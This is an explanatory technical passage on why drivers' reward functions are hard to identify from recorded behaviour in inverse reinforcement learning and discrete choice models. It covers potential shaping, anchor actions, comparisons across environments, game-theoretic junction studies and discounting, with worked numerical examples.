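Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\sigma$ is the choice noise, and $s'$ is the next state. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of anything one step further in the future.

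Multiplying the reward and the choice noise $\sigma$ by the same positive constant $c$ leaves every choice probability unchanged, because $Q$ and $V$ are also multiplied by $c$ and the ratio $(Q-V)/\sigma$ stays the same. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, therefore set the noise to one and measure rewards in units of the noise. Qu, He and Duan (2024), in *3DIOC*, find the same ambiguity in controllers that optimise exactly.

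This ambiguity does not affect trade-offs, so an analyst can still compare how many seconds two drivers would give up for the same reduction in risk. But the analyst cannot tell which driver minds waiting more in absolute terms. A traffic engineer might want to know this when deciding whom to delay at a junction.

Adding the same constant to the reward of every step also leaves the driving unchanged, as long as drivers cannot affect the number of steps. Drivers can affect it when they choose a route. The 1.4-second penalty that the Pittsburgh taxi drivers placed on each extra road segment was such a constant, and it affected their choices because some routes had more segments than others.

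### Rewarding the outcome or the act

Suppose a driver behind a lorry can stay there, which is worth 0, or overtake. Overtaking ends well with probability 0.99, which is worth +1, and in a crash with probability 0.01, which is worth −50. These crash probabilities are far higher than on real roads, to keep the arithmetic simple. Without discounting, the long-run value of overtaking is

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-50) = 0.49$$

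and with a choice noise of one, the driver overtakes with probability $e^{0.49}/(1+e^{0.49})$, or 62%.

A rival reward function assigns a reward of 0.49 to overtaking itself and zero to what happens afterwards. It also predicts a 62% probability of overtaking, so no amount of driving under these conditions can distinguish the two reward functions. If rain raises the crash probability to 0.05, overtaking is worth $0.95 - 2.5 = -1.55$ to a driver who cares about outcomes, and its probability falls to 17.5%. The rival function still predicts 62%, because it assigns no penalty to a crash.

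Assuming that only outcomes count would still not identify the weights. If a good outcome is worth +2 and a crash −149, overtaking on a dry road is again worth $1.98 - 1.49 = 0.49$.

| Reward function | Overtakes in the dry | Overtakes in the rain |
|---|---|---|
| +1 for a good outcome, −50 for a crash | 62% | 17.5% |
| +2 for a good outcome, −149 for a crash | 62% | 0.4% |
| 0.49 for overtaking, nothing for outcomes | 62% | 62% |

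An automated car could learn any of these from dry-weather recordings and pass every test on a dry road.

### Potential shaping

Choice probabilities contain less information than they seem to. With the noise set to one, the log-odds of two actions equal the difference between their long-run values:

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$$

Behaviour therefore reveals only differences in long-run value between actions available in the same state. The 62% shows that overtaking is worth 0.49 more than staying, but not whether the driver gains this from the manoeuvre itself or from its consequences. Raising the long-run value of every action in a state by the same amount does not change behaviour.

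Cao and colleagues count how many numbers the policy leaves undetermined. With 1,000 traffic situations and three actions in each, there are 3,000 rewards to find. The three probabilities in each situation add up to one, so perfect knowledge of the policy gives only 2,000 independent numbers. The 1,000 missing numbers correspond to the values $V$, one per situation. An analyst can choose these values freely and still find a reward function that fits the driving perfectly.

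Potential shaping describes this freedom. Take any function $h$ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, E[h(s')] - h(s)$$

The driver receives $h$ for a state on entering it and loses it on leaving. Without discounting, these gains and losses cancel over a whole trip except for $h$ at the start, which the driver cannot change, and $h$ at the end, which can be set to zero.

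The reward for overtaking is an example. Let $h$ be +1 after a good outcome, −50 after a crash and 0 everywhere else. Overtaking then earns the expected value of $h$ in the next state, which is 0.49. After either outcome, subtracting $h$ from the original reward of +1 or −50 leaves 0.

Kang gives a short proof that shaping leaves behaviour unchanged. Guess that the new long-run values are $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - h(s)$. Subtracting the same number from every action's value lowers $V$ by that number, so $V'(s) = V(s) - h(s)$. Putting this into the equation for long-run value gives

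$$r'(s,a) + \gamma E[V'(s')] = r(s,a) + \gamma E[h(s')] - h(s) + \gamma E[V(s')] - \gamma E[h(s')] = Q(s,a) - h(s)$$

which confirms the guess, since for $\gamma$ below one the equation has only one solution. Within a state, $h(s)$ is the same for every action, so it cancels from the choice probabilities.

The converse is also true. For a given transition model, discount factor and choice noise, two reward functions produce the same policy only if they differ by potential shaping. Kang credits this result to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar, who published it in 2002, and to Cao and colleagues, who stated it for the models used in machine learning. To see why it holds, rearrange the equations for $Q$ and $\pi$ into

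$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma E[V(s')]$$

If two reward functions $r_1$ and $r_2$ share a policy, subtracting one equation from the other removes $\log \pi$ and leaves $r_2 - r_1 = \gamma E[h(s')] - h(s)$, where $h = V_1 - V_2$.

The formula uses the expected value of $h$, which matters when the transition probabilities change. As Cao and colleagues recount, Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping preserves the best policies in every environment if the added reward depends on the state the agent actually reaches. With such a reward, a driver would receive −50 in advance more often in the rain and would overtake less. The fixed added reward of 0.49 is an average over dry-road outcomes, so it is wrong in the rain, where the probabilities differ. A reward estimated for each situation and action may contain averages like this, and we can't tell from the estimate which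 transition probabilities went into them.

The log-probabilities of a driver's own choices are also a reward function that fits those choices perfectly, as van der Laan and colleagues point out. In the dry-road example, they are about −0.48 for overtaking and −0.97 for staying. This reward only restates the behaviour, but it is enough for some purposes, such as comparing policies. Under the log-probabilities and every reward function in the table, a driver who always overtakes on a dry road does better by 0.49 than one who never does. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that differences in value between policies always match in this way, as long as the transition model and the discount factor stay the same.

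The ambiguity is therefore harmless for imitating drivers under unchanged conditions. But as Rawat and Rust explain, economists estimate preferences largely to predict the effects of changes that have no close precedent, and the ambiguity can ruin those predictions.

### Features that vary together

Driving studies usually estimate a few weights on chosen features instead of a separate reward for every state and action. This rules out most forms of shaping, but the recordings must still contain enough variation to determine the weights.

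If every choice offers speed and risk in the same proportion, as in the first example of pulling out from behind a lorry, many pairs of weights fit equally well. The likelihood is flat along the line that joins these pairs. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that, for rewards linear in the features, these flat directions are exactly the ones behaviour cannot identify.

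A common remedy is to add a small penalty on large weights. This produces a single answer, but it may not be a sensible one. In the example where 73% of drivers pull out, the pair of weights with the smallest sum of squares is 4 for speed and −2 for risk, which would mean drivers enjoy risk.

Estimating the weights takes far more data in directions where the likelihood is nearly flat. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the squared error, multiplied by the curvature of the likelihood, falls in inverse proportion to the number of recorded trajectories. A direction with a hundredth of the curvature therefore needs about a hundred times as many trajectories for the same accuracy. In the earlier example, the standard error on the risk weight rose from about 1 to 54 when speed and risk were almost proportional, so restoring the original precision would take nearly 3,000 times as many drivers.

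Their guarantee also holds when the reward function is wrong, for instance because it lacks a feature. More data then brings the estimates closer to the weights with which the model best imitates the drivers, which may differ from the drivers' actual weights.

### Events that never occur

An analyst can in principle infer how much drivers mind crashing without seeing a crash, if the risk varies and drivers respond to it. In the table, for example, the crash weights of −50 and −149 predict different behaviour in the rain. But the analyst also needs to know the crash probability of each manoeuvre, which is hard to estimate from recordings that contain no crashes.

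The German motorway study by Siebinga and colleagues contained 5,581 lane changes, all of them safe. After $n$ trials without an accident, the usual 95% upper limit on the accident probability is about $3/n$, which here is 0.05%, and the lower limit is zero. Suppose a driver would give up 0.5 units of reward to avoid the crash risk of a lane change. The weight on a crash is 0.5 divided by the crash probability, so it must be at least about 930 but has no upper limit. Accident statistics can supply the probability for a whole population, but not for one driver's manoeuvre, and drivers may believe the probability is different.

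### Steady traffic

Long recordings can also contain little information if nothing much happens in them. Wang, Delle Monache and Work (2021), in *Identifiability of car-following dynamics*, examine this problem for several models, including the intelligent driver model, the rule that controlled the simulated cars in the US-101 study. It sets a following car's acceleration to

$$\dot v = a_{\max}\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_f}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{a_{\max}\, b}}$$

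where $v$ is the car's speed, $s$ the gap to the car ahead and $\Delta v$ the speed at which that gap is closing. The driver's characteristics are the speed on an empty road $v_f$, the gap at a standstill $s_0$, the preferred time gap $T$, the maximum acceleration $a_{\max}$ and the preferred braking $b$.

Behind a car that holds a constant speed, the follower settles down until both $\dot v$ and $\Delta v$ are zero. The braking parameter $b$ appears only in a term multiplied by $\Delta v$, so it drops out. The acceleration parameter $a_{\max}$ now only multiplies a bracket that equals zero, so it can take any positive value. The gap becomes

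$$s = \frac{s_0 + vT}{\sqrt{1 - (v/v_f)^4}}$$

At 20 m/s, a driver with $v_f$ = 33 m/s, a standstill gap of 2 metres and a time gap of 1.5 seconds follows at 34 metres. An hour of driving at this speed and gap would not show whether the driver brakes gently or hard. It also would not determine the other parameters, because a standstill gap of 8 metres and a time gap of 1.2 seconds give the same 34 metres.

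These parameters describe a driving rule, not a reward function, but reward functions have the same problem. On a steady stretch, acceleration and jerk are zero, and so are the slopes of their squares. A driver who optimised exactly would therefore drive the same way there whatever the weights on these two features.

Wang and colleagues showed that the parameters of the intelligent driver model are identifiable in theory when the lead car's speed varies. They then searched for parameter values that differed as much as possible but still produced practically the same gaps behind such a car. For the intelligent driver model, the values remained similar. The time gaps, for example, were 2.8 and 2.9 seconds.

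A simpler model failed the test. In it, the driver's acceleration is $C/s^{k}$ times the difference in speed between the two cars, where $s$ is the gap between them. The search found that $C = 130$ with $k = 1$ fits as well as $C = 600$ with $k = 1.36$. The test began with a gap of 73 metres, where drivers with these two pairs of values react almost identically. At 20 metres, the second driver would react nearly 60% more strongly.

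Measurement error makes this worse. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies whose best fits to real data had mean squared errors of 1–2 m² in the gap. They conclude that when errors are present, very different parameters can fit equally well in each of the four models they tested.

### Knowing the reward of one action

Economists often remove the ambiguity from potential shaping by assuming that they already know the reward of one action in every state, which Kang calls the anchor action. For example, they might assume that a customer who buys nothing gets a reward of zero. If the anchor action $a_s$ has a reward of zero, the earlier formula for the reward turns into an equation for $V$ alone:

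$$V(s) = \gamma\, E[V(s') \mid s, a_s] - \log \pi(a_s \mid s)$$

This has a single solution, and putting it back into the formula gives the reward of every other action.

In the overtaking example, staying behind is a natural anchor, with a reward of 0, but the states after overtaking also need anchors. The driver makes no further choices in those states, so setting their anchors means stating how good or bad each outcome is. From the same data, an analyst who sets both outcomes to 0 will recover the reward of 0.49 for the act of overtaking, while one who sets them to +1 and −50 will conclude that the driver cares only about outcomes.

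Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation, not a restriction on preferences. This is right about fit, because a wrong anchor fits the data as well as the right one. A wrong anchor causes problems only when conditions change. In driving, assigning zero reward everywhere to keeping one's lane and speed would imply that being five metres behind a lorry is, at that moment, no worse than having an open road.

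van der Laan and colleagues generalise the idea by fixing the average reward over several actions in each state. They suggest that the average could come from separate data in which researchers observed rewards directly, which would be better than choosing zero for convenience. Such data hardly exist for how drivers feel about a narrow gap.

### Restricting the form of the reward

An analyst may instead assume that the reward depends only on the driver's situation and not on the action, which rules out a reward for the act of overtaking. This is still not enough to identify the weights, because the pairs +1 and −50, and +2 and −149, both satisfy the assumption. Kang states the exact condition: no non-constant potential may have an expected next value that is the same for every action in each state. Actions must therefore lead to sufficiently varied states. The overtaking example fails the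 condition because a non-constant potential can give overtaking's mixture of good outcomes and crashes the same average as staying behind.

If the assumption is false and drivers also care about the action itself, the estimate includes those feelings in the value of the outcome. For example, a driver who dislikes the effort of changing lanes would seem to care less about getting ahead or more about avoiding a crash.

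It is more practical to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. Different gaps in the same recording can then serve the same purpose as dry and wet roads, because the same weight on risk has to fit the driver's choices at every gap. However, the features have to be the right ones. In the German motorway study, time to collision was not among the features, so the weight on closeness had to compensate for it, and the resulting simulated drivers crashed.

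Cao and colleagues also show that the way behaviour changes as a known end point approaches can determine the reward up to a constant, provided that the reward stays the same over time, the analyst knows the final reward, and actions have sufficiently varied effects. Drivers on a slip road might provide such data, since they have fewer chances to merge as the lane runs out. But if they also become more anxious, the reward changes over time, and an analyst using this method will attribute the effects of their anxiety to something else.

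### Comparing two environments

The most informative data come from people with the same reward function acting under different transition models. Each environment gives its own expression for the reward, and the two must agree:

$$\log \pi_1(a \mid s) + V_1(s) - \gamma E_1[V_1(s')] = \log \pi_2(a \mid s) + V_2(s) - \gamma E_2[V_2(s')]$$

With 1,000 situations and three actions, this gives 3,000 equations for 2,000 unknown values. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if the environments differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition in terms of shaping: identification fails if shaping the original reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward.

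Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this condition into a test a computer can run. To pass, the matrix of the equations must have a rank one less than the number of unknowns. The matrix had this rank in all 100 randomly generated environments with 18 states and five actions.

In the overtaking example, rain provides the second environment. Let $x$ be the reward for the act of overtaking, $g$ the reward for a good outcome and $-L$ the reward for a crash. If 62% of drivers overtake in the dry and 17.5% in the rain, then

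$$x + 0.99g - 0.01L = 0.49, \qquad x + 0.95g - 0.05L = -1.55$$

Subtracting gives $g + L = 51$, and therefore $x + g = 1$. The original values of 0, 1 and 50 for $x$, $g$ and $L$ fit, but so do 1, 0 and 51, which would describe a driver who enjoys overtaking and does not care about being in front. Observing the driver in more kinds of weather would not separate these two sets of values, because overtaking always leads to one of the same two outcomes. Both sets predict log-odds of $1 - 51p$ for any crash probability $p$, so either is enough to predict overtaking in any weather. Their predictions would differ only if the driver had a new kind of option, such as a side road that leads past the lorry without overtaking.

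Rolland and colleagues prove that a reward can often predict behaviour in a new environment without being fully identifiable. They show this in a simulated grid where the wind pushes the agent off course. The reward remained ambiguous no matter how many wind patterns they used. But after observing optimal behaviour under four patterns, they could recover a reward that produced the right behaviour under new ones.

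The ambiguity remained because the agent cannot influence the wind. Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state changes independently of the rest and of the agent's actions, no number of environments is enough to identify the full reward. Weather is like this for drivers. Someone may hate driving in the rain, but if the rain is equally unpleasant whatever they do, their choices on the road will not show it. This doesn't matter for predicting how they drive, but it would matter for estimating how happy they are.

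Restricting the form of the reward can also remove this ambiguity. In a model of business investment with 400 states and 20 actions, Rolland and colleagues could not determine an unrestricted reward from two environments. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, they could determine it exactly from the same two environments.

Comparing environments also works only if they differ enough to outweigh the noise in the data. With 100 drivers observed in the dry and 100 in the rain, the estimate of $g + L$ is 51 with a standard error of about 8. If the rain raised the crash probability only from 0.010 to 0.011, the standard error would be about 290. Cao and colleagues warn about this instability, and errors in the estimated transition model add to it.

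The main assumption is that the drivers' reward function is the same in both environments. Suppose that spray from the lorry makes staying behind it in the rain unpleasant, with a reward of −1 instead of 0. The log-odds of overtaking in the rain are then −0.55 and 37% of drivers overtake. An analyst who assumes that only the crash probability has changed will calculate

$$g + L = \frac{0.49 + 0.55}{0.05 - 0.01} = 26$$

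and conclude that drivers mind crashing about half as much as they really do.

A third environment can expose this mistake. On an icy road with no spray and a crash probability of 0.1, the analyst's estimate predicts that 14% of drivers will overtake, but fewer than 2% actually would. The NGSIM recordings are too short for this test, but a car that logged the same commute for a year could provide the data.

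## Safety against progress at junctions and crosswalks

A driver waiting to turn into a busy road has to guess what an approaching driver will do, and that driver may be guessing about them too. To estimate the weights drivers put on safety and progress in such a situation, an analyst has to assume how drivers reason about each other. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023), in *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving*, examined how much the estimated weights depend on this assumption.

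A weight is rationalisable if it makes the action a driver took the best one available. Unlike the maximum-entropy model, this approach assumes no noise in the driver's choices and considers one decision at a time. Each decision is therefore consistent with a range of weights, sometimes a wide one.

### A driver waiting to turn right

In the worked example, a driver can wait or turn right, while a car going straight on can speed up or slow down. Each outcome gives the turning driver a safety score and a progress score, both from −1 to 1.

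| Turning driver's action | Other car speeds up | Other car slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | safety 0.5, progress 0.1 | safety 0.8, progress 0.1 |
| Turn | safety −0.9, progress 1.0 | safety 0.2, progress −0.5 |

Since only the ratio of the weights matters, let $s$ be the weight on safety and $1-s$ the weight on progress.

Suppose the driver waits and the other car speeds up. In a Nash equilibrium, each driver's action is the best reply to what the other actually does. Waiting must therefore be worth at least as much as turning in front of an accelerating car:

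$$0.5s + 0.1(1-s) \;\ge\; -0.9s + 1.0(1-s)$$

This simplifies to $2.3s \ge 0.9$, so any safety weight from about 0.39 to 1 fits. The driver could value a unit of safety at as little as 0.64 units of progress, or could place no value on progress at all.

Nash reasoning assumes that the driver correctly predicted what the other car would do. Sarkar and colleagues also consider two models in which the driver makes no prediction. A maxmax driver compares the best outcome of each action, and a maxmin driver compares the worst. For the maxmax driver, the best outcome of waiting is worth $0.8s + 0.1(1-s)$, and the best outcome of turning is worth the larger of $-0.9s + 1.0(1-s)$ and $0.2s - 0.5(1-s)$. Waiting is therefore at least as good as turning if $s$ is 0.35 or more. For the maxmin driver, waiting is better whatever the value of $s$, so we can't infer anything about $s$ from the decision to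 wait.

These ranges also depend on the scores. In the example, turning in front of a car that slows down scores −0.5 for progress, which is oddly lower than the score for waiting. If it scored 1.0, the ranges for maxmax and maxmin would change considerably.

| Assumed reasoning | Safety weights that fit, original scores | Safety weights that fit, changed score |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.39 to 1 | 0.39 to 1 |
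| Maxmax | 0.35 to 1 | 0.60 to 1 |
| Maxmin | 0 to 1 | 0.39 to 1 |

An analyst could avoid choosing among such models by assuming only that the driver responded sensibly to some belief about the other car. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer (2008), in *The Identification Power of Equilibrium in Simple Games*, studied what economists can learn about people's payoffs under assumptions of this kind. Weaker assumptions about reasoning leave more payoffs possible. With the original scores in the right-turn example, every safety weight would remain possible, because a driver who expected the other car to slow down would do better on both safety and progress by waiting.

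None of these calculations includes any concern for the other driver, although someone with a prosocial social value orientation might wait out of consideration.

### The same merges under three models of reasoning

Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021) found that assumptions about how drivers reason can change which concern seems to matter most. In *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, they fitted weights on safety, progress and comfort to 30 real forced merges from the INTERACTION dataset. In each merge, one car had to move into a lane that another car occupied.

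Tian and colleagues' model sorts drivers by how many steps ahead they reason about each other. A level-0 driver treats other cars as stationary objects, a level-1 driver expects others to be at level 0, and so on. The model infers each driver's level along with the weights. They compared it with a model that puts everyone at level 1, and one in which each driver plans as if they already knew the other's actual path.

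With inferred levels, the merging drivers appeared to balance all three concerns, while the drivers with right of way cared mainly about progress and comfort. When everyone was at level 1, both groups seemed to care mainly about safety and comfort. In the third model, the weights for drivers with right of way emphasised either safety or progress, depending on which of 15 random starting points the fitting used.

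The model with inferred levels correctly predicted whether drivers would yield in 93% of 15 further merges, compared with 73% and 60% for the other two models. This supports its account of how drivers reason, although the sample is so small that each merge changes the score by nearly seven percentage points. The result is weaker evidence for the weights. Tian and colleagues find it intuitive that drivers with right of way leave safety to others, but the level-1 result, that drivers avoid collisions even when they have priority, would also have seemed intuitive.

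The best model of reasoning may also depend on the situation. In the thesis *Empirical Game Theoretic Models for Autonomous Driving*, which contains an earlier version of the rationalisability study, Sarkar (2022) compared models on a broad set of manoeuvres at a busy junction. Following the traffic rules predicted 78% of the manoeuvres correctly, more than any other model. Rule-following did much worse when the analysis included only the moments when a driver had to decide whether to go.

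Aradillas-Lopez (2025), in *Estimation and inference in discrete games with uncertain behavior*, shows how to estimate payoffs when any of several reasoning models might have produced each choice. The method requires an observable variable that accounts for the connection between how people reason and the circumstances that affect their payoffs. Heavy traffic, for instance, could change both what a driver gains by going and how carefully the driver thinks about other cars. Traffic recordings may not contain a variable that accounts for this connection.

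### Thresholds for safety

A weighted sum implies that enough progress can make up for any loss of safety. Traffic psychologists have long proposed an alternative, in which drivers tolerate risk up to a certain level and otherwise get on with the journey. Sarkar and colleagues represent this with a threshold $\gamma$. If an outcome's safety score is above $\gamma$, the driver values it by its progress score. If not, the driver values it by its safety score:

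$$\text{value} = \begin{cases} \text{safety} & \text{if safety} \le \gamma \\ \text{progress} & \text{if safety} > \gamma \end{cases}$$

Under Nash reasoning, a driver with a threshold below −0.9 would turn while the other car speeds up, because both actions are safe enough and turning brings more progress. With any threshold from −0.9 to 1, waiting is better, so the driver's decision to wait rules out only very reckless thresholds.

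The formula is flawed because it can compare one action's safety score with another's progress score. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 and the other car slows down. Turning falls below the threshold, so the formula uses its safety score of 0.2. Waiting meets the threshold, so the formula uses its progress score of 0.1. The formula then recommends turning, although waiting is better for both safety and progress. A rule closer to the psychological idea would first exclude unsafe actions and then choose the fastest of the rest.

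### Why explaining every choice proves little

Sarkar and colleagues applied both methods to drone recordings of 1,667 encounters at an intersection, 2,441 at a roundabout and 288 at a crosswalk. At the intersection, a driver was about to turn left or right while another car went straight on. At the roundabout, a driver was about to enter, and at the crosswalk the other road users were pedestrians. According to the thesis, every driver could only wait or proceed.

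Weighted sums could explain every choice in all three places, whichever reasoning model they were combined with. The results for thresholds were more varied.

| Choices that some threshold explains | Intersection | Roundabout | Crosswalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 68% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Maxmax | 72.2% | 56.8% | 66.9% |
| Maxmin | 72.3% | 56.9% | 64.3% |

Waiting is usually safer, and proceeding usually brings more progress. Under Nash reasoning, a safety weight of 1 then explains anyone who waits, and a weight of 0 explains anyone who proceeds. The method would have explained every driver equally well if each had done the opposite, so its fit doesn't show that drivers use weighted sums.

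Economists have the same problem when they test theories of consumer choice. In *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, Beatty and Crawford (2011) point out that people may pass such a test only because almost any behaviour would pass. They use a measure proposed by Reinhard Selten, which is the share of observed behaviours that pass minus the share of possible behaviours that would pass. If both waiting and proceeding can always be explained, every possible behaviour passes, so a pass rate of 100% scores zero.

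The right-turn example also casts some doubt on the perfect result for maxmin. No weight can explain why a maxmin driver would turn in that example, because the worst outcome of turning is always worse than that of waiting. One might expect at least a few such cases among more than 4,000 real encounters. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that their approximate solver may have made it easier to find weights for maxmax and maxmin, so some of the passes may not be exact solutions.

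The thresholds' failures are also hard to interpret. With two options and Nash reasoning, only safety counts when the threshold is 1, and only progress counts when it is low enough. If a weighted sum can explain a choice, the published formula should therefore fail only when the chosen action has the lowest possible safety score, −1, because no permitted threshold is below that. If the calculations followed the formula, the 32% of failures at the intersection would mean that drivers very often chose actions with the worst possible safety score. It is more likely that the safety score reaches its minimum too easily than that so many drivers were reckless.

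A more demanding test would check whether one weight or threshold explains several decisions by the same driver. If a driver waited in the right-turn example and then turned in a situation that required a safety weight below 0.3, no single weight would explain both decisions under Nash reasoning.

### Weights at the extremes

The estimated safety weights were mostly close to 0 or close to 1. Sarkar and colleagues take this to mean that drivers tend to concentrate on either safety or progress instead of balancing them. But their method of choosing one weight from each range would produce this pattern even if all drivers balanced safety and progress.

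From all the weights that fit, the method selects the one that gives the driver's action the highest value. In the right-turn example, waiting is worth $0.4s + 0.1$ under Nash reasoning. This is highest at $s = 1$, so the method selects 1 if the driver waits, although any weight above 0.39 would fit. Turning is worth $1 - 1.9s$, which is highest at $s = 0$, so the method selects 0 if the driver turns.

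A driver whose safety weight is always 0.5 waits in the example and gets an estimate of 1. At the next junction the gap is larger, so turning scores 0.2 for safety and 1.0 for progress, while waiting scores the same as before. The driver turns and gets an estimate of 0. The estimate changes with the driver's choice even though the weight stays the same, so it provides hardly any information about how much the driver cares about safety.

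Sarkar and colleagues' main evidence on whether preferences are stable comes from comparing vehicles grouped by speed, within each combination of place and reasoning model. The weights differed significantly in 72% of the comparisons and the thresholds in 42%. Where there was a difference, faster drivers had lower safety weights. But if the weight mainly reflects whether a driver waited, this may only mean that drivers who were about to wait had already slowed down.

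The lower figure for thresholds does not show that they are a more stable trait of drivers. Where a range of thresholds fitted, the study plotted its midpoint instead of an extreme value. For the driver who waits in the example, the range from −0.9 to 1 has a midpoint of 0.05. Wide ranges like this one would help produce the near-zero average thresholds that the study found, whatever the drivers' actual thresholds were. Many choices also had no threshold that fitted, which left fewer thresholds to compare and made significant differences harder to find.

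Even the direction of speed's effect on the thresholds is uncertain. The 2023 paper reports lower thresholds at higher speeds, which would mean faster drivers tolerate more risk, but Sarkar's thesis reports higher thresholds.

### Better predictions

Sarkar and colleagues also tested whether the estimates help predict what drivers will do. They used 80% of the encounters to train a regression tree, a model that makes predictions by repeatedly dividing the data into groups. The tree predicted the weight or threshold from a driver's speed, the place, the manoeuvre and the assumed reasoning. They then used the predicted values to predict choices in the other 20%, and repeated the process with 30 random splits of the encounters.

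The predictions were more accurate than those made with equal weights on safety and progress under every model of reasoning that Sarkar and colleagues tried. Weighted sums were more accurate than thresholds at the intersection and the roundabout, but less accurate at the crosswalk. They suggest that thresholds suit situations in which drivers are especially cautious. They report the gains only in a chart, and the crosswalk result is based on about 58 test encounters in each split.

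Equal weights are also an easy baseline to beat, and their meaning depends on how the researchers scaled the scores. According to the thesis, this baseline did about as well as random guessing, or worse, in parts of the intersection data and at the crosswalk.

The tree did not predict the weights very precisely, with a typical error of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. If every weight were either 0 or 1, always guessing 0.5 would give an error of 0.5.

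Better choice predictions also do not show that the weights measure preferences. A weight near 1 mostly means that the driver waited, so a tree that predicts weights from speed is indirectly predicting who will wait. A useful comparison would be a tree that predicts waiting or proceeding directly from the same information, without safety scores, progress scores or a model of reasoning. If this second tree did equally well, the reward function would have added nothing to the predictions.

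### Changing values or the wrong kind of reward

A better method might still find weights that change from one junction to the next. The drivers' values might be changing, or the reward function might have the wrong form, which would make even a driver with fixed values seem to change.

Consider a driver with a constant threshold of 0, who faces these two choices:

| | Wait | Proceed | Driver's choice | Safety weights that fit |
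|---|---|---|---|---|
| First junction | safety 0.8, progress 0.1 | safety 0.1, progress 1.0 | Proceed | 0.56 or less |
| Second junction | safety 0.4, progress 0.1 | safety −0.1, progress 1.0 | Wait | 0.64 or more |

At the first junction, proceeding and waiting are both safe enough, so the driver proceeds, which is faster. At the second, proceeding is not safe enough, so the driver waits. No single weight on safety fits both decisions, so an analyst who assumes a weighted sum of safety and progress will conclude that the driver cared more about safety at the second junction.

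An analyst who assumes thresholds can also misread a driver with constant weights. Such a driver accepts more danger when there is more to gain, so the analyst will think that the driver's tolerance for risk keeps changing. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* proposes a third form, in which people rank their aims and a lower aim matters only when the higher ones do not settle the choice. An analyst who assumes any one of these forms can mistakenly see unstable preferences in a driver who follows another.

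A missing feature can have the same effect. Sarkar and colleagues mention comfort as a concern of drivers but include only safety and progress in their analysis. Stopping within 20 metres takes steady braking of about 1.7 m/s² from 30 km/h, but 4.8 m/s² from 50 km/h, which is close to an emergency stop. A driver who proceeds at 50 km/h may do so to avoid braking that hard, and a model without comfort will assign that driver a lower weight on safety.

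A change in a driver's values and a feature missing from the model can sometimes be two descriptions of the same behaviour. A driver who is late for work will accept smaller gaps than usual. One analyst might say that the weight on progress has gone up, and another that the weight is constant but each minute of delay now has worse consequences. Both accounts can predict the same driving, and choosing between them is part of the wider problem of separating what people want from how they decide.

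Other cases are easier to test. Sarkar and colleagues recommend a controlled follow-up experiment. In a simulator, researchers could randomly set each driver's speed on the way to a junction, so that it didn't reflect the driver's earlier decisions. If the same person accepted smaller gaps at higher speeds even after the analysis accounted for braking, the trade-off would really depend on speed. Researchers could also fit a weight and a threshold separately to half of each person's decisions and see which better predicted the other half.

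## Short planning horizons and noisy perception

A driver can seem to care little about a danger because they do not plan far enough ahead or cannot see it clearly. Studies of recorded trajectories usually fix the planning horizon in advance and assume drivers see other cars' positions and speeds as accurately as the camera records them. If these assumptions are wrong, the fitting process compensates by changing the reward weights. Potential shaping leaves the reward ambiguous even when the analyst knows the driver's discount factor, and an unknown discount factor adds to the ambiguity.

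### A danger five seconds ahead

Suppose that braking now lowers the driver's utility by 1 but avoids a danger five seconds ahead. The driver gives the danger a weight of $w$, discounted by a factor of $g$ for each second of delay. With the choice noise set to one, the log-odds of braking are $w g^5 - 1$.

For a driver with a weight of 2 and a discount factor of 0.87, avoiding the danger is worth $2 \times 0.87^5 = 0.997$. For a driver with a weight of 10 and a discount factor of 0.63, it is worth $10 \times 0.63^5 = 0.992$. Both drivers are almost indifferent and brake about half the time, although one minds the danger five times as much as the other. An analyst who assumed a discount factor of 0.87 for everyone would infer a weight of about 2 for both.

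Dangers at other distances separate the two drivers. The table gives their probabilities of braking.

| Distance to the danger | Weight 2, discount factor 0.87 | Weight 10, discount factor 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 63% | 95% |
| 5 seconds | 50% | 50% |
| 10 seconds | 38% | 29% |

With three equally spaced distances, the analyst does not even need to know the cost of braking $c$ or the choice noise $\sigma$. The log-odds at distance $t$ are $L(t) = (w g^t - c)/\sigma$, so

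$$\frac{L(t+2d) - L(t+d)}{L(t+d) - L(t)} = g^d$$

The braking effort $c$ cancels in the differences, and the weight $w$ and the noise cancel in their ratio. Once $g$ is known, the log-odds also give $w/c$, the trade-off between danger and braking effort.

Two distances, say 5 and 10 seconds, are enough to identify the reward function if two drivers share it and have the same choice noise but discount differently. With the noise set to one, the drivers' choices give four log-odds for four unknowns (the weight, the cost and two discount factors), and only one solution has a positive weight. If both drivers discount alike, the second driver adds no information. Differences in discounting can therefore help to identify a reward function, but only if the drivers share it, which they may not.

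The calculation also assumes that a distant danger is as certain as a near one. On a real road, the lorry ahead may speed up or turn off before the driver reaches it. If the chance that the danger is still there falls by 13% every second, a driver who does not discount the future will behave the same as one who is certain of the danger and has a discount factor of 0.87 per second. An analyst whose transition model leaves out this chance will wrongly conclude that the first driver is short-sighted.

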